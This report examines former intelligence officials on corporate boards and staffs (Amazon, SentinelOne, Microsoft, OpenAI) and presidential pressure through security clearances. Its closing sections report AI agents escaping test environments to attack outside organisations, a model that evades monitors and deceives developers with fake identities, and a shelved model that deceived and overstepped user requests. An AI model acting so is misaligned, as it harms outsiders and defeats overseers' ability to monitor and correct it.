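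Disclosure of this kind would show what Alexander did, but not whether an evaluator thought better of Amazon because a respected former NSA director sat on its board, which could happen without any contact. The closest remedy would be for evaluators to declare whether they had served under a member of a bidder's board. A company can most easily do its part by recording a recusal before it bids, when doing so takes almost no effort. The same assurance is much less convincing after a rival has complained.

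### The objection to Alexander himself

Other critics objected to Alexander's record at the NSA. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it. Another appeals court ruled the programme unlawful on 2 September 2020, a week before Amazon's announcement. Snowden mocked the appointment on Twitter with a joke about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

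The objection to Alexander's appointment is understandable because Amazon sells microphones and cameras for people's homes and stores data for many other companies. The audit committee, the first one he joined, now reviews data privacy, among other subjects. Someone who defended the bulk collection of phone records might be willing to let the state see more than most customers would. Customers abroad might worry more, since American law protects them less.

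In Alexander's defence, the programme began before he took over the NSA, and he did not run it in secret from the other branches of government. A special court had approved it repeatedly under two presidents. A single board member has no power to hand over customers' data, and there is no public evidence that Amazon answered government requests differently while he was on the board. His knowledge of how a state collects data might even have helped Amazon stop other states from doing it.

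Recusal cannot resolve this objection. A director who owns shares in a supplier can leave the room when the board discusses that supplier, but a director's views on surveillance affect every discussion of privacy. A board that appoints a former intelligence chief has to decide whether it is comfortable with those views, and it would benefit from another director who holds different ones.

### Does expertise on the board prevent breaches?

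Amazon has not publicly credited Alexander with any particular improvement in its security, so the case for his seat rests on the general claim that companies are safer when their directors understand security. Researchers have tested this claim in different ways. For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed directors and the people who report to them. Frank's doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, compared breach records with the make-up of boards. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* did the same and also examined how serious the breaches were.

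| Study | Evidence | Who counts as an expert | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowry and colleagues | 41 interviews with 38 people | Directors who had been directly responsible for managing cybersecurity | Oversight by non-experts is mostly symbolic |
| Frank | 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 breaches | Directors with backgrounds in technology, cybersecurity, consulting or a Big Four accounting firm | Most kinds of expertise and committee go with more breaches; cybersecurity committees go with fewer when each company is compared with itself |
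| *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* | 22,106 company-years from 2010 to 2021, with 428 breaches | Directors with a degree related to information technology | No clear link to total breaches; fewer of three kinds, and fewer records lost |

The interviews are the best evidence on how expertise might help. Lowry and colleagues spoke to 20 directors, five of them experts, and to 18 security executives and consultants. They found that non-expert directors take the duty seriously but often ask questions such as "How are we doing?" and cannot judge the answer. Many rely on the company's head of security, whom they are supposed to supervise, to teach them what to ask. One consultant said that anyone can download a first question, and that expertise shows in the second, third and fourth.

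Among participants whose views the researchers could classify, only three of 13 non-expert directors thought that expertise made a substantial difference to a board's questions, compared with all five expert directors and 12 of the 13 executives and consultants. Expert directors and consultants have an interest in saying that expertise matters. Executives have less of one, because a knowledgeable director makes their lives harder. One head of security admitted that his company commissioned an outside review only because an expert director pushed for it, and that the review forced his team to measure its weaknesses. At another company, a non-expert director met the security staff every two months, and an executive there described the meetings as hours of training for the director.

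This is persuasive about the quality of supervision, but the study did not measure whether the companies with experts had fewer breaches.

Frank found that most kinds of board expertise, as well as specialised committees, were associated with more breaches. Frank's explanation is that companies often appoint experts after an attack. A well-informed board may also be more likely to discover and disclose a breach, in which case a higher count could reflect good supervision.

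Frank then compared each company with itself over time and found that breaches were less likely in years when it had a cybersecurity committee. That is encouraging for a company like Amazon, but companies' habit of creating committees after breaches can also produce this result. Suppose a company has one breach in ten years, in the fifth, and creates a committee in the sixth. It has had one breach in five years without a committee and none in five years with one, even if the committee does nothing useful.

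*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* reports that boards with more IT graduates suffered fewer attacks through phishing (emails that trick staff into giving away access), wrong security settings and unauthorised access. They did not have significantly fewer breaches in total, or fewer malware attacks. The paper suggests that these directors improve staff habits more than technical defences.

This finding rests on very few cases. On average, IT graduates held 0.1 per cent of board seats. If boards with an IT graduate typically had ten seats, only about 1 per cent of the company-years, or roughly 220, included such a director. Phishing attacks occurred in 0.3 per cent of all company-years, so we would expect fewer than one among those 220 (0.003 × 220 ≈ 0.7). The expected figures for wrong settings and unauthorised access are about 0.4 and 0.9.

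The paper's simplest estimate for phishing is also close to what its model would produce if companies with those boards had suffered no phishing attacks. The whole effect could be the difference between one attack and none. Its further checks, which use earlier years' boards and correct for how companies choose directors, rely on the same few directors.

Another problem with the finding on severity is that the study counts companies with no breach as having lost zero records. Companies with more IT graduates on their boards lost fewer records on average, but this may be because they had fewer breaches rather than because they contained them better. Their total breach costs were not significantly lower. The study also found that companies tend to add IT graduates to the board after an attack, which supports Frank's account of why expertise and breaches are correlated.

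### Running an agency is a different kind of expertise

None of these studies measures what a former intelligence chief knows. Lowry and colleagues would probably count Alexander as an expert because he had led organisations that defend networks, but they probably would not count a former CIA director or infantry general. The study of IT graduates would classify a general with a physics degree as a non-expert, however long he had worked on network defence.

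Running the NSA is also a different job from running security at a company. The NSA's director leads tens of thousands of people, relies on specialists for technical decisions, and has legal powers and a budget that no company's head of security can match. Much of the agency's work is breaking into other people's systems. A company's head of security spends far more time persuading colleagues to accept a slower login or delay a product. A board member who has done that job would be better at judging whether the security team is getting its way.

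A former NSA director knows more about what a determined foreign intelligence service can do, which matters most to companies that such services want to steal from. The studies count only breaches that companies discover and disclose, and competent spies try to keep their thefts from being discovered. The studies therefore do not show whether a former NSA director would help protect a company against foreign spies.

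Alexander also had experience with insider theft, because Snowden copied the NSA's documents while Alexander was in charge. Alexander later told Congress that the agency would require two people for certain work on its systems, and he announced plans to cut the number of system administrators by about 90 per cent. An AI developer has a similar weakness, since a trained model is a set of files that an employee with enough access could copy. A director who had dealt with the Snowden leak would have good reason to ask how many employees could do that alone. He would also have to check several months later whether the number had fallen, which is hard to do properly on a committee that meets twice a year.

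## SentinelOne and Microsoft: former officials whom the president turned against

In 2025 Donald Trump acted against two former officials in senior corporate jobs and also put pressure on both their employers. A president has a good deal of power over a company's government business. People who disliked Keith Alexander's record at the NSA could object to his seat on Amazon's board, but they had no such power over Amazon.

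Chris Krebs, who worked for the security software company SentinelOne, had been the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and election systems. Lisa Monaco, who worked for Microsoft, had been deputy attorney general. Neither had run an intelligence agency, and neither sat on their employer's board.

### The signers of the laptop letter

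Trump's first clearance order of 2025 concerned former intelligence officials. In October 2020, 51 of them had signed a public letter about emails from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was then running against Trump. They wrote that the emails' appearance had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", but added that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop was genuine, and prosecutors used it as evidence against Hunter Biden in 2024.

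On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the revocation of any clearances the signers still held. Many had company roles. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, sat on the board of the software company Oracle, and Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, sat on the board of M&T Bank. The order did not threaten Ledgett's seat, because a bank director does not need to read secret documents. It mattered more to signers who consulted for intelligence agencies, because that work requires a clearance.

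Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced in March that she had carried out the order and had also revoked the clearances of several other people, including Monaco. Trump confirmed this in a memorandum on 22 March. If a person on his list held a clearance through a private employer, the agency that had granted it was to notify the employer of the revocation. In August Gabbard withdrew clearances from 37 more current and former officials.

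### The memorandum on Krebs

Krebs had angered Trump in November 2020 by vouching for the security of the election Trump had just lost. Trump dismissed him on Twitter. Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* reproduces the posts. Krebs then founded a consultancy with Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief. SentinelOne bought it in November 2023, according to CTech, and made Krebs its chief intelligence and public policy officer.

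On 9 April 2025, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*. It ordered agencies to revoke any active clearance Krebs held and to suspend clearances held by people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", pending a review of whether those clearances were in the national interest. It also ordered the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to examine Krebs's conduct in government and everything CISA had done in the previous six years.

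It is unclear whether the first instruction had any effect, because Krebs did not answer when Zero Day asked whether he held an active clearance. The second could affect people who had never met him. Trump did not define "associated", so any organisation that employed or consulted Krebs had reason to wonder whether the instruction would also apply to it. On the same day he signed a similar memorandum about Miles Taylor, a former homeland security official, which named the University of Pennsylvania.

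### What SentinelOne said and filed

SentinelOne responded the same day in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025), calling the White House a "crucial collaborator" and promising to cooperate with any review. It said that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. It had more than 2,700 employees at the end of that month, so the order covered less than 0.4 per cent of them. The company did not defend Krebs in the statement, and described the order as concerning "his prior role as a government employee".

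Krebs resigned on 16 April. According to The Record's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying ‘this is my fight’*, he told colleagues that the fight was his and not the company's. SentinelOne called the resignation a personal decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone encouraged him to leave, but a company in this position would not have to, because an executive who cares about his colleagues can see that they may lose work because of him.

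His departure also makes it impossible to know how much keeping him would have hurt the company. In *Trump targets SentinelOne exec in act of revenge* (2025), Globes doubted that SentinelOne could sign new agreements with federal agencies while it employed him. The memorandum did not forbid such agreements, but a contracting officer might have preferred to avoid the risk.

SentinelOne's shares fell on 10 April, but it is hard to tell whether the loss of a few clearances contributed, because the whole market was moving sharply. The S&P 500 lost about 3.5 per cent that day, after jumping 9.5 per cent the day before when Trump paused most of his new tariffs.

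SentinelOne's SEC filings are more informative. Listed companies must warn investors of significant risks, and SentinelOne changed one of its warnings after the memorandum.

| Filing | What the company warned could harm its government sales |
|---|---|
| Annual report, March 2025 | An agency refusing to grant a certification or clearance |
| Quarterly report for February to April 2025 | Refusal, suspension or revocation of certifications or clearances, "including corporate or individual security clearances", by an agency, executive order or other government action |
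| Annual report, March 2026 | The same as in the quarterly report |

The older version of the risk warning listed reputational harm and concern among other agencies as consequences, and the new one added "loss of sales and business opportunities". SentinelOne kept that wording a year later, so its lawyers evidently thought the risk had outlasted Krebs's employment. The warning describes what could happen and does not show whether any employee's clearance was suspended.

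There is no sign that the order seriously damaged SentinelOne. In the 2026 report the company still had its FedRAMP authorisation, which cloud companies need to sell to federal agencies, and its workforce had grown to more than 2,900. It also repeated that government sales had never been a significant part of its revenue, so it could tell investors that the order was immaterial more easily than a supplier that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon.

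The consequences were much worse for Krebs himself. About three weeks after the memorandum, officials told *The New York Times* that he was under federal investigation and had lost his membership of a fast-track customs programme, according to Mediaite's *DOJ’s Shocking Investigation Into Chris Krebs For Stating Trump Lost 2020 Election*. They did not say which agencies were investigating or why.

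### The silence of other security companies

SentinelOne's competitors knew Krebs well, and many depended on the agency he had built. Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025) reports that Reuters asked 33 large companies and three industry groups to comment on Trump's action, and only one of the 36 did.

Individual companies had good reasons to stay silent. One that spoke up would have gained little beyond goodwill, and might have been named in the next memorandum. If thirty had signed a joint statement, the risk to each would have been much smaller, but somebody had to organise it and sign first. That is hard for direct competitors, particularly when a rival's trouble may bring them customers.

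Individuals and campaigners, who had no government sales to protect, were quicker to defend Krebs than cybersecurity companies were. By 15 April lawmakers and former cybersecurity officials had begun to defend him, according to Axios' *Cyber community slowly rallies around Krebs* (2025). The digital rights group EFF also called on security professionals to speak up. A company that appoints a former official cannot count on help from its industry if the government turns on that person.

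### Trump's demand to Microsoft

Monaco had a longer career in national security than Krebs. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Lisa Monaco*, she was chief of staff at the FBI, assistant attorney general for national security, and White House adviser on homeland security and counter-terrorism from 2013 to 2017. As deputy attorney general under President Biden, she helped run the Justice Department while it prosecuted Trump. She joined Microsoft in 2025 to lead its relations with governments around the world.

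On 26 September 2025 Trump wrote on Truth Social that Microsoft should dismiss Lisa Monaco immediately. He called her a menace to national security and pointed to Microsoft's large government contracts. The day before, a grand jury had indicted James Comey, a former FBI director whom Trump had urged prosecutors to pursue, as Arise News' *Trump Demands Microsoft Fire Lisa Monaco Over Security Concerns* notes.

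Trump also cited the revocation of Lisa Monaco's security clearance as a reason for Microsoft to fire her, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Calls for Microsoft to Fire Former Biden Aide Lisa Monaco* (2025). The argument was circular, because his own administration had revoked the clearance six months earlier. By that reasoning, anyone who lost a clearance for political reasons could also lose a private job because of it.

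This time the president presented the demand as his opinion rather than issuing an order, and he did not threaten to cancel any contract. Microsoft could therefore ignore him without breaking any rule, but it had no official decision to challenge in court.

Microsoft did not comment. The Stack contrasted this with Intel's response a month earlier, when Trump called on security grounds for the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Intel publicly backed Tan within hours, Tan met Trump, and Trump then praised him.

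| Company | Trump's action in 2025 | The company's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne | Ordered the suspension of staff clearances, April | Promised to cooperate | Krebs resigned after a week |
| Intel | Called for Tan to resign, August | Defended Tan publicly and negotiated | Tan stayed |
| Microsoft | Called for Monaco's dismissal, September | No comment | Monaco stayed |

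Monaco was still in her job in mid-2026. Microsoft's *Digital Sovereignty in Practice* (2026) advertised a Berlin event where she was due to speak in May, and she later signed a cybersecurity agreement with the Australian government on Microsoft's behalf. Silence may have worked because it gave Trump nothing to argue with. He may also have lost interest, and Microsoft is hard to punish because the federal government does much of its office work on the company's software.

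Dismissing Monaco would have hurt Microsoft's credibility in Europe. European governments worry that Washington could interfere with the data they store with American companies, and in April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if necessary to protect them. Much of Monaco's work was to make that promise believable. If Microsoft had removed her at the president's request, European officials would have had reason to doubt that it would resist him over their data.

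### Clearances as leverage

To do classified work, a company needs a clearance for the premises and systems where it handles classified information, and the people doing the work need personal clearances. The government can suspend either kind. Suspending personal clearances is quicker than cancelling a contract, which usually requires the government to pay the supplier's termination costs.

Suppose an AI developer has 60 engineers cleared to maintain its models on a secret network. If the government suspends all 60 clearances pending a review, the work stops that day, although the contract is still in force. New engineers may need most of a year to get clearances. The government has not accused the company of anything and does not have to say when the review will end. If the developer believes the review would end sooner without a particular adviser, it has a strong incentive to part with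 that person.

The pressure depends on how much of a company's work is classified, which explains why the order itself had little effect on SentinelOne. Other customers, such as banks, might also hesitate to buy security software from a company whose staff have just lost their clearances, even if the reason has nothing to do with the software.

Krebs described the government as "pulling its levers to punish dissent" through clearances and contracts, and compared his case to the treatment of several law firms, according to The Hill's *Former top CISA official leaving SentinelOne to challenge Trump administration probe*. Trump had ordered clearances suspended at firms whose clients or lawyers he objected to, and had told agencies to review contracts with the firms' clients. Nine firms made agreements with him, together promising hundreds of millions of dollars in free legal work, and four others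 sued. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in 2026 went further, because it targeted a company's product rather than its employees.

Political change had affected connected companies before. After the 1994 elections, companies with directors tied to the losing party received less in contracts. But those companies lost an advantage, whereas SentinelOne faced a penalty because of one employee.

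### The administration's case, and the courts

The administration's legal argument is strong. A clearance gives access to government secrets, which the president is responsible for protecting. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that no one has a right to a clearance and that outside reviewers should not second-guess an agency's judgement about whom to trust. Someone who has left government usually has less need of access, so withdrawing it is not necessarily a punishment.

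Its case is stronger against some people than others. Two weeks before an election, the signers of the laptop letter used their old titles to give weight to a suspicion that proved wrong. Some were CIA contractors at the time. A president could reasonably conclude that they had traded on their access for political ends.

The main charge against Krebs was that CISA had pressed social media companies to suppress conservative opinions. The Federalist's *Trump's Next Target In Dismantling The Censorship Complex Is CISA* (2025), an opinion article in a conservative magazine, supported the memorandum on these grounds and called for Congress to make the administration's policies permanent. CISA did forward reports of false election posts to the platforms in 2020. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that the agency had probably violated the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court threw out that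 ruling the next year because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries. It is therefore fair to ask whether CISA went too far.

Trump weakened this case by adding that Krebs had "falsely and baselessly denied" that the 2020 election was rigged. Recounts, audits and dozens of court rulings confirmed that Krebs was right. With the memorandum, Trump punished him partly for an accurate public statement he made as part of his job. It is also hard to see what his conduct in 2020 had to do with SentinelOne's engineers, who became his colleagues three years later.

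Judges have put some limits on such orders. In 2025 four federal trial judges ruled for the law firms that had sued, finding that Trump had retaliated against the firms for their clients and opinions. The government appealed. Mark Zaid, who represents whistleblowers and lost his security clearance in the same March memorandum as Monaco, also sued. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali blocked the government from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid because no agency had assessed him individually, but left agencies free to revoke his clearance through their normal procedures.

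These rulings are of limited use to a company. Zaid waited about nine months for his, and Krebs had left SentinelOne within a week. An agency that follows its usual procedures and gives an ordinary security reason will also be much harder to challenge than a president who names his targets and explains why he dislikes them.

### What would be different for a director

A chief executive can dismiss an employee in an afternoon, but under Delaware law directors generally can't remove a fellow director. Shareholders can, or the board can decline to renominate the director at the next annual meeting. If a president demanded a director's removal, the company would therefore find it harder to end the dispute quickly, and the director would have time to think.

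A director has a legal reason to consider resigning that Krebs did not have in the same form. If a director's presence caused the company to lose its government business, the other directors might argue that the duty of loyalty called for a resignation. But if directors always resign when a president objects, presidents will object more often. The board could reasonably decide that keeping an honest director was in the company's long-term interest, and courts would probably respect that decision.

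Most directors can keep their seats without a clearance. A company with classified contracts must have certain senior managers cleared, but it can formally exclude other directors from access to classified information. An excluded director could still question managers about security in general, though not about a classified warning. The exception is foreign-owned contractors such as Leonardo DRS, where a proxy holder who lost a clearance could no longer serve.

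The greater danger to a board's independence is that a former official may defer to the government without being threatened. A retired general may earn more from classified consulting, or from other boards that require a clearance, than from the company's own fees. If the Pentagon asked the company for something the other directors thought unwise, the general would know that opposing the request might cost him that other income. If he voted with the government, the minutes would not show whether he did so for that reason or because he agreed. Before appointing a former official, a nominating committee could ask how much of the candidate's income depends on a clearance, since a director with little to lose could more easily refuse such a request.

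Companies might try to avoid the problem by choosing career officers over political appointees like Monaco. That probably lowers the risk, but Trump dismissed a career officer, General Timothy Haugh, as head of the NSA in April 2025 after the activist Laura Loomer questioned his loyalty. Appointing former officials from both parties would give a company friends in any administration, but it would not protect those officials from an order that names them.

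## OpenAI: Paul Nakasone and the Safety and Security Committee

Trump appointed Paul Nakasone, a career military officer, to lead the NSA and Cyber Command in 2018. Biden kept him on, and he retired in February 2024. Four months later he joined OpenAI's board. Like Keith Alexander at Amazon, he is an intelligence veteran in the strict sense. Nakasone also joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can now delay the release of the company's models, while Amazon's security committee reviews how that company protects its systems.

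### Why OpenAI wanted him

OpenAI (2024) gave mostly defensive reasons when it announced the appointment on 13 June. It said it needed to protect the supercomputers that train its models, its customers' data, and its model weights, the numbers that store what a model learns in training. It also expected Nakasone to help it understand how AI could detect cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks faster.

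In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to new products. According to Fortune (2024), the board announced a new Safety and Security Committee less than ten days after the team closed. Three directors and Sam Altman, the chief executive, led the committee, so Altman was helping to review his own company's safety decisions.

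Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) interpreted the appointment as an attempt to convince sceptics that OpenAI was taking safety seriously. The appointment was a poor answer to the resignations, because Nakasone's expertise is in network security and the departed researchers had worked on controlling models. Responsible Statecraft accused OpenAI of using safety concerns to push through a revolving-door appointment.

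Edward Snowden attacked OpenAI the next day, writing "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" in a post quoted by Roytburg (2024). He said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, evidently meaning surveillance.

Nakasone had also publicly supported renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American communications companies without individual warrants, including messages they exchange with Americans. Congress renewed it in April 2024, two months before he joined OpenAI. People tell ChatGPT about their health, work and marriages, so it was reasonable to ask how a supporter of that law would regard a government request for their conversations.

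Snowden overstated his case, because the government can obtain data from an American company by serving a legal order and does not need a friendly director. A former NSA chief could still affect how hard OpenAI resists an order that its lawyers consider too broad, and outsiders would probably not hear about it because such orders are usually secret.

### The case for a former NSA director

The best argument for the appointment is the risk of model theft. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but its weights would probably fit on a few portable drives. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights would have the model without paying for the research, and could remove its safeguards.

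In July 2024, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology, though not its code or models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, had warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to keep secrets from the Chinese government. OpenAI said it had not dismissed him for raising the concern.

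Nakasone was unusually well qualified to help. In 2023, as NSA director, he had announced the agency's AI Security Center, whose work includes helping American developers protect their models from foreign spies, and few people knew more about what those spies could do. His secrecy agreement would have stopped him from telling the other directors much of what he knew, but he could still judge whether OpenAI's plans adequately accounted for the threat.

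OpenAI tightened its security afterwards. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted which staff could see sensitive projects, added fingerprint checks and kept some systems offline. The newspaper linked these changes to DeepSeek, a Chinese rival that OpenAI accused of copying its models' output. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, lists stricter isolation of its systems and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. One would hope a former NSA director would press for such measures, but there is no public evidence that Nakasone did, and a competent head of security might have introduced them anyway.

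OpenAI's security also failed badly in a way that few people had in mind in 2024. In 2026 some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the agents reached Australian government medical data and that the company seemingly told officials only weeks later. Nakasone's presence did not prevent this. A career spent watching for foreign intruders and disloyal employees only partly prepares someone for a system that breaks out on its own, although isolation and monitoring help against all three.

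### How the committee gained its power

At first, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it had 90 days to produce them. Nakasone joined the committee when he became a director (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent body without Altman and gave it authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had addressed its concerns (Fortune, 2024).

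| From | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman; Paul Nakasone from June | Recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Zico Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Supervising evaluations and delaying launches |
| October 2025 | The same four | The same, as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation |
| September 2026 | The same four, as far as is known, and Paul Christiano | The same |

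Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo is chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Seligman is a former general counsel of Sony. Nakasone was the only one of the four with a career in security.

OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025. The non-profit that controlled the company became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owns 26 per cent of the Group, appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees safety and security in the whole company.

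OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, who had reviewed the reorganisation. In it, OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations, according to Fortune (2025). The memorandum gives Kolter the right to attend every meeting of the Group's board and to see the safety information that board receives. He does not vote there, so that he has no obligations to the Group's other shareholders.

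Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, concluded that the new structure gave the Foundation the legal power to halt the release of a model, but thought that how OpenAI used the structure might matter more than its legal form.

In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell AP whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential. Without that information, outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that has never needed to use its power from one that is unwilling to use it.

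The Foundation's financial interests complicate its oversight. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation and makes up nearly all its wealth, so ordering a long delay to an important model could cost it billions of dollars on paper. Nakasone, D'Angelo and Seligman also sit on the Group's board, where they are responsible for its commercial success. The memorandum sets out which consideration comes first, but the three directors must themselves keep safety and commercial interests separate.

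### Paul Christiano's arrival, and whether Nakasone remains

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government.

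Christiano is far more worried about AI than most directors of AI companies. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, though he described these figures as rough statements of belief. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company. He wanted outsiders to judge AI developers by verifiable behaviour and results. The committee's proceedings are confidential and do not meet that standard.

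Like Kolter, he attends the Group's board without a vote. OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the reorganisation, a second Foundation director would not sit on the Group's board, and his appointment appears to fulfil that promise about seven weeks before the deadline. Two of the committee's five members now have no vote on the Group's board, up from one of four. If the committee decides by majority, the three who sit on both boards can still outvote them.

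He is also a current government official. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models. He will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations there. Federal law already forbids officials from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation on whose board they sit, so he had little choice about staying out of OpenAI matters. The arrangement prevents an obvious conflict of interest, but the government cannot use one of its most experienced evaluators for the work he knows best.

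Nakasone very probably still sits on the committee. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) listed him as a member in June. The article was written partly with AI, so it warrants some caution, but it agrees with earlier reports. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September, it named only Kolter among his new colleagues, but it did not describe Christiano as replacing anyone.

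### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI held back

The committee faced two important decisions in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability on the company's own scale. Such a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed the release for extra testing, and it reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

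The Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026) states that the committee had the final decision on releases including this one. But OpenAI did not mention the committee in its safety overview, and Kolter had made no public comment on the agents' attacks on outside systems. If the committee approved the release, this was the decision where Nakasone's experience should have mattered most.

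In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also admitted that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had made unauthorised attacks in simulated cyber exercises more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented fake identities to deceive software developers. The two sets of tests cover different situations, so both can be correct, but the British findings concern the sort of harm a security committee would most want to know about before a launch.

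On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, also reported failures on alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, highlighted the model's failure to stay within its tasks.

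The decision was expensive for OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI kept the underlying model as a basis for future versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Jain, a manager, explained the decision, and OpenAI did not say whether the committee had ordered it, approved it or only heard about it. Jackson called it a "seemingly unilateral" decision by the company and praised it, but argued that no private company should make that decision.

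The committee may have voted to stop the release and left the announcement to staff. Managers may instead have stopped it themselves because the test results were so poor, in which case the committee did not need to act. Or they may have stopped it to avoid a formal rejection they expected from the committee, whose power would then have mattered even though it was not used. Christiano had joined 19 days earlier, which would make a casual approval less likely but does not show what happened.

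Whichever it was, the problems in GPT-6.1 were in Kolter's and Christiano's field. A former NSA director can understand why a deceptive model is dangerous, but he would need specialists to tell him whether a test for deception was any good. The case shows that OpenAI will give up a launch on safety grounds, but it is not evidence for or against the value of having Nakasone there.

### Nakasone's other interests

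Nakasone has taken on several other roles since leaving the NSA, some of them in businesses close to OpenAI's.

| Organisation | What it does | His role |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic Ventures | Invests in cybersecurity start-ups | Strategic adviser since 2024 |
| WitnessAI | Helps companies control how staff use AI tools | Director since December 2024 |
| Accrete | Develops AI software | Adviser to the board |
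| Neuberger Berman Mutual Funds | Invests for the public | Board member |
| Nakasone Group | Advises on national security | Founder and chairman since August 2026 |

Nakasone also leads a national security institute at Vanderbilt University. Intelligence Community News' *Paul Nakasone joins Accrete as strategic board advisor* lists most of these posts, and ExecutiveBiz's *Former NSA Chief Paul Nakasone Unveils National Security Advisory Firm* (2026) covers the newest, at the Nakasone Group. The firm's chief executive is Brett Goldstein, who once ran the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology unit.

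WitnessAI is the closest to OpenAI's business. It sells software that shows a company which outside AI applications its employees use and lets it set rules about what they may type into them (WitnessAI, 2024). ChatGPT is the best-known of these applications. Axios (2024) reported that Ballistic had incubated WitnessAI, so when Nakasone joined WitnessAI's board he was already advising one of its backers. His job at Ballistic includes assessing investments and supporting its portfolio companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone Joins Ballistic Ventures as Strategic Advisor*.

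These roles seemed harmless in 2024, when OpenAI was mainly a buyer of security, but the company has since become a seller. By July 2026 its cyber defence programme, Daybreak, had agreements giving organisations in Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries special access to OpenAI's models. In September OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak members first. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is steering the company further into cybersecurity.

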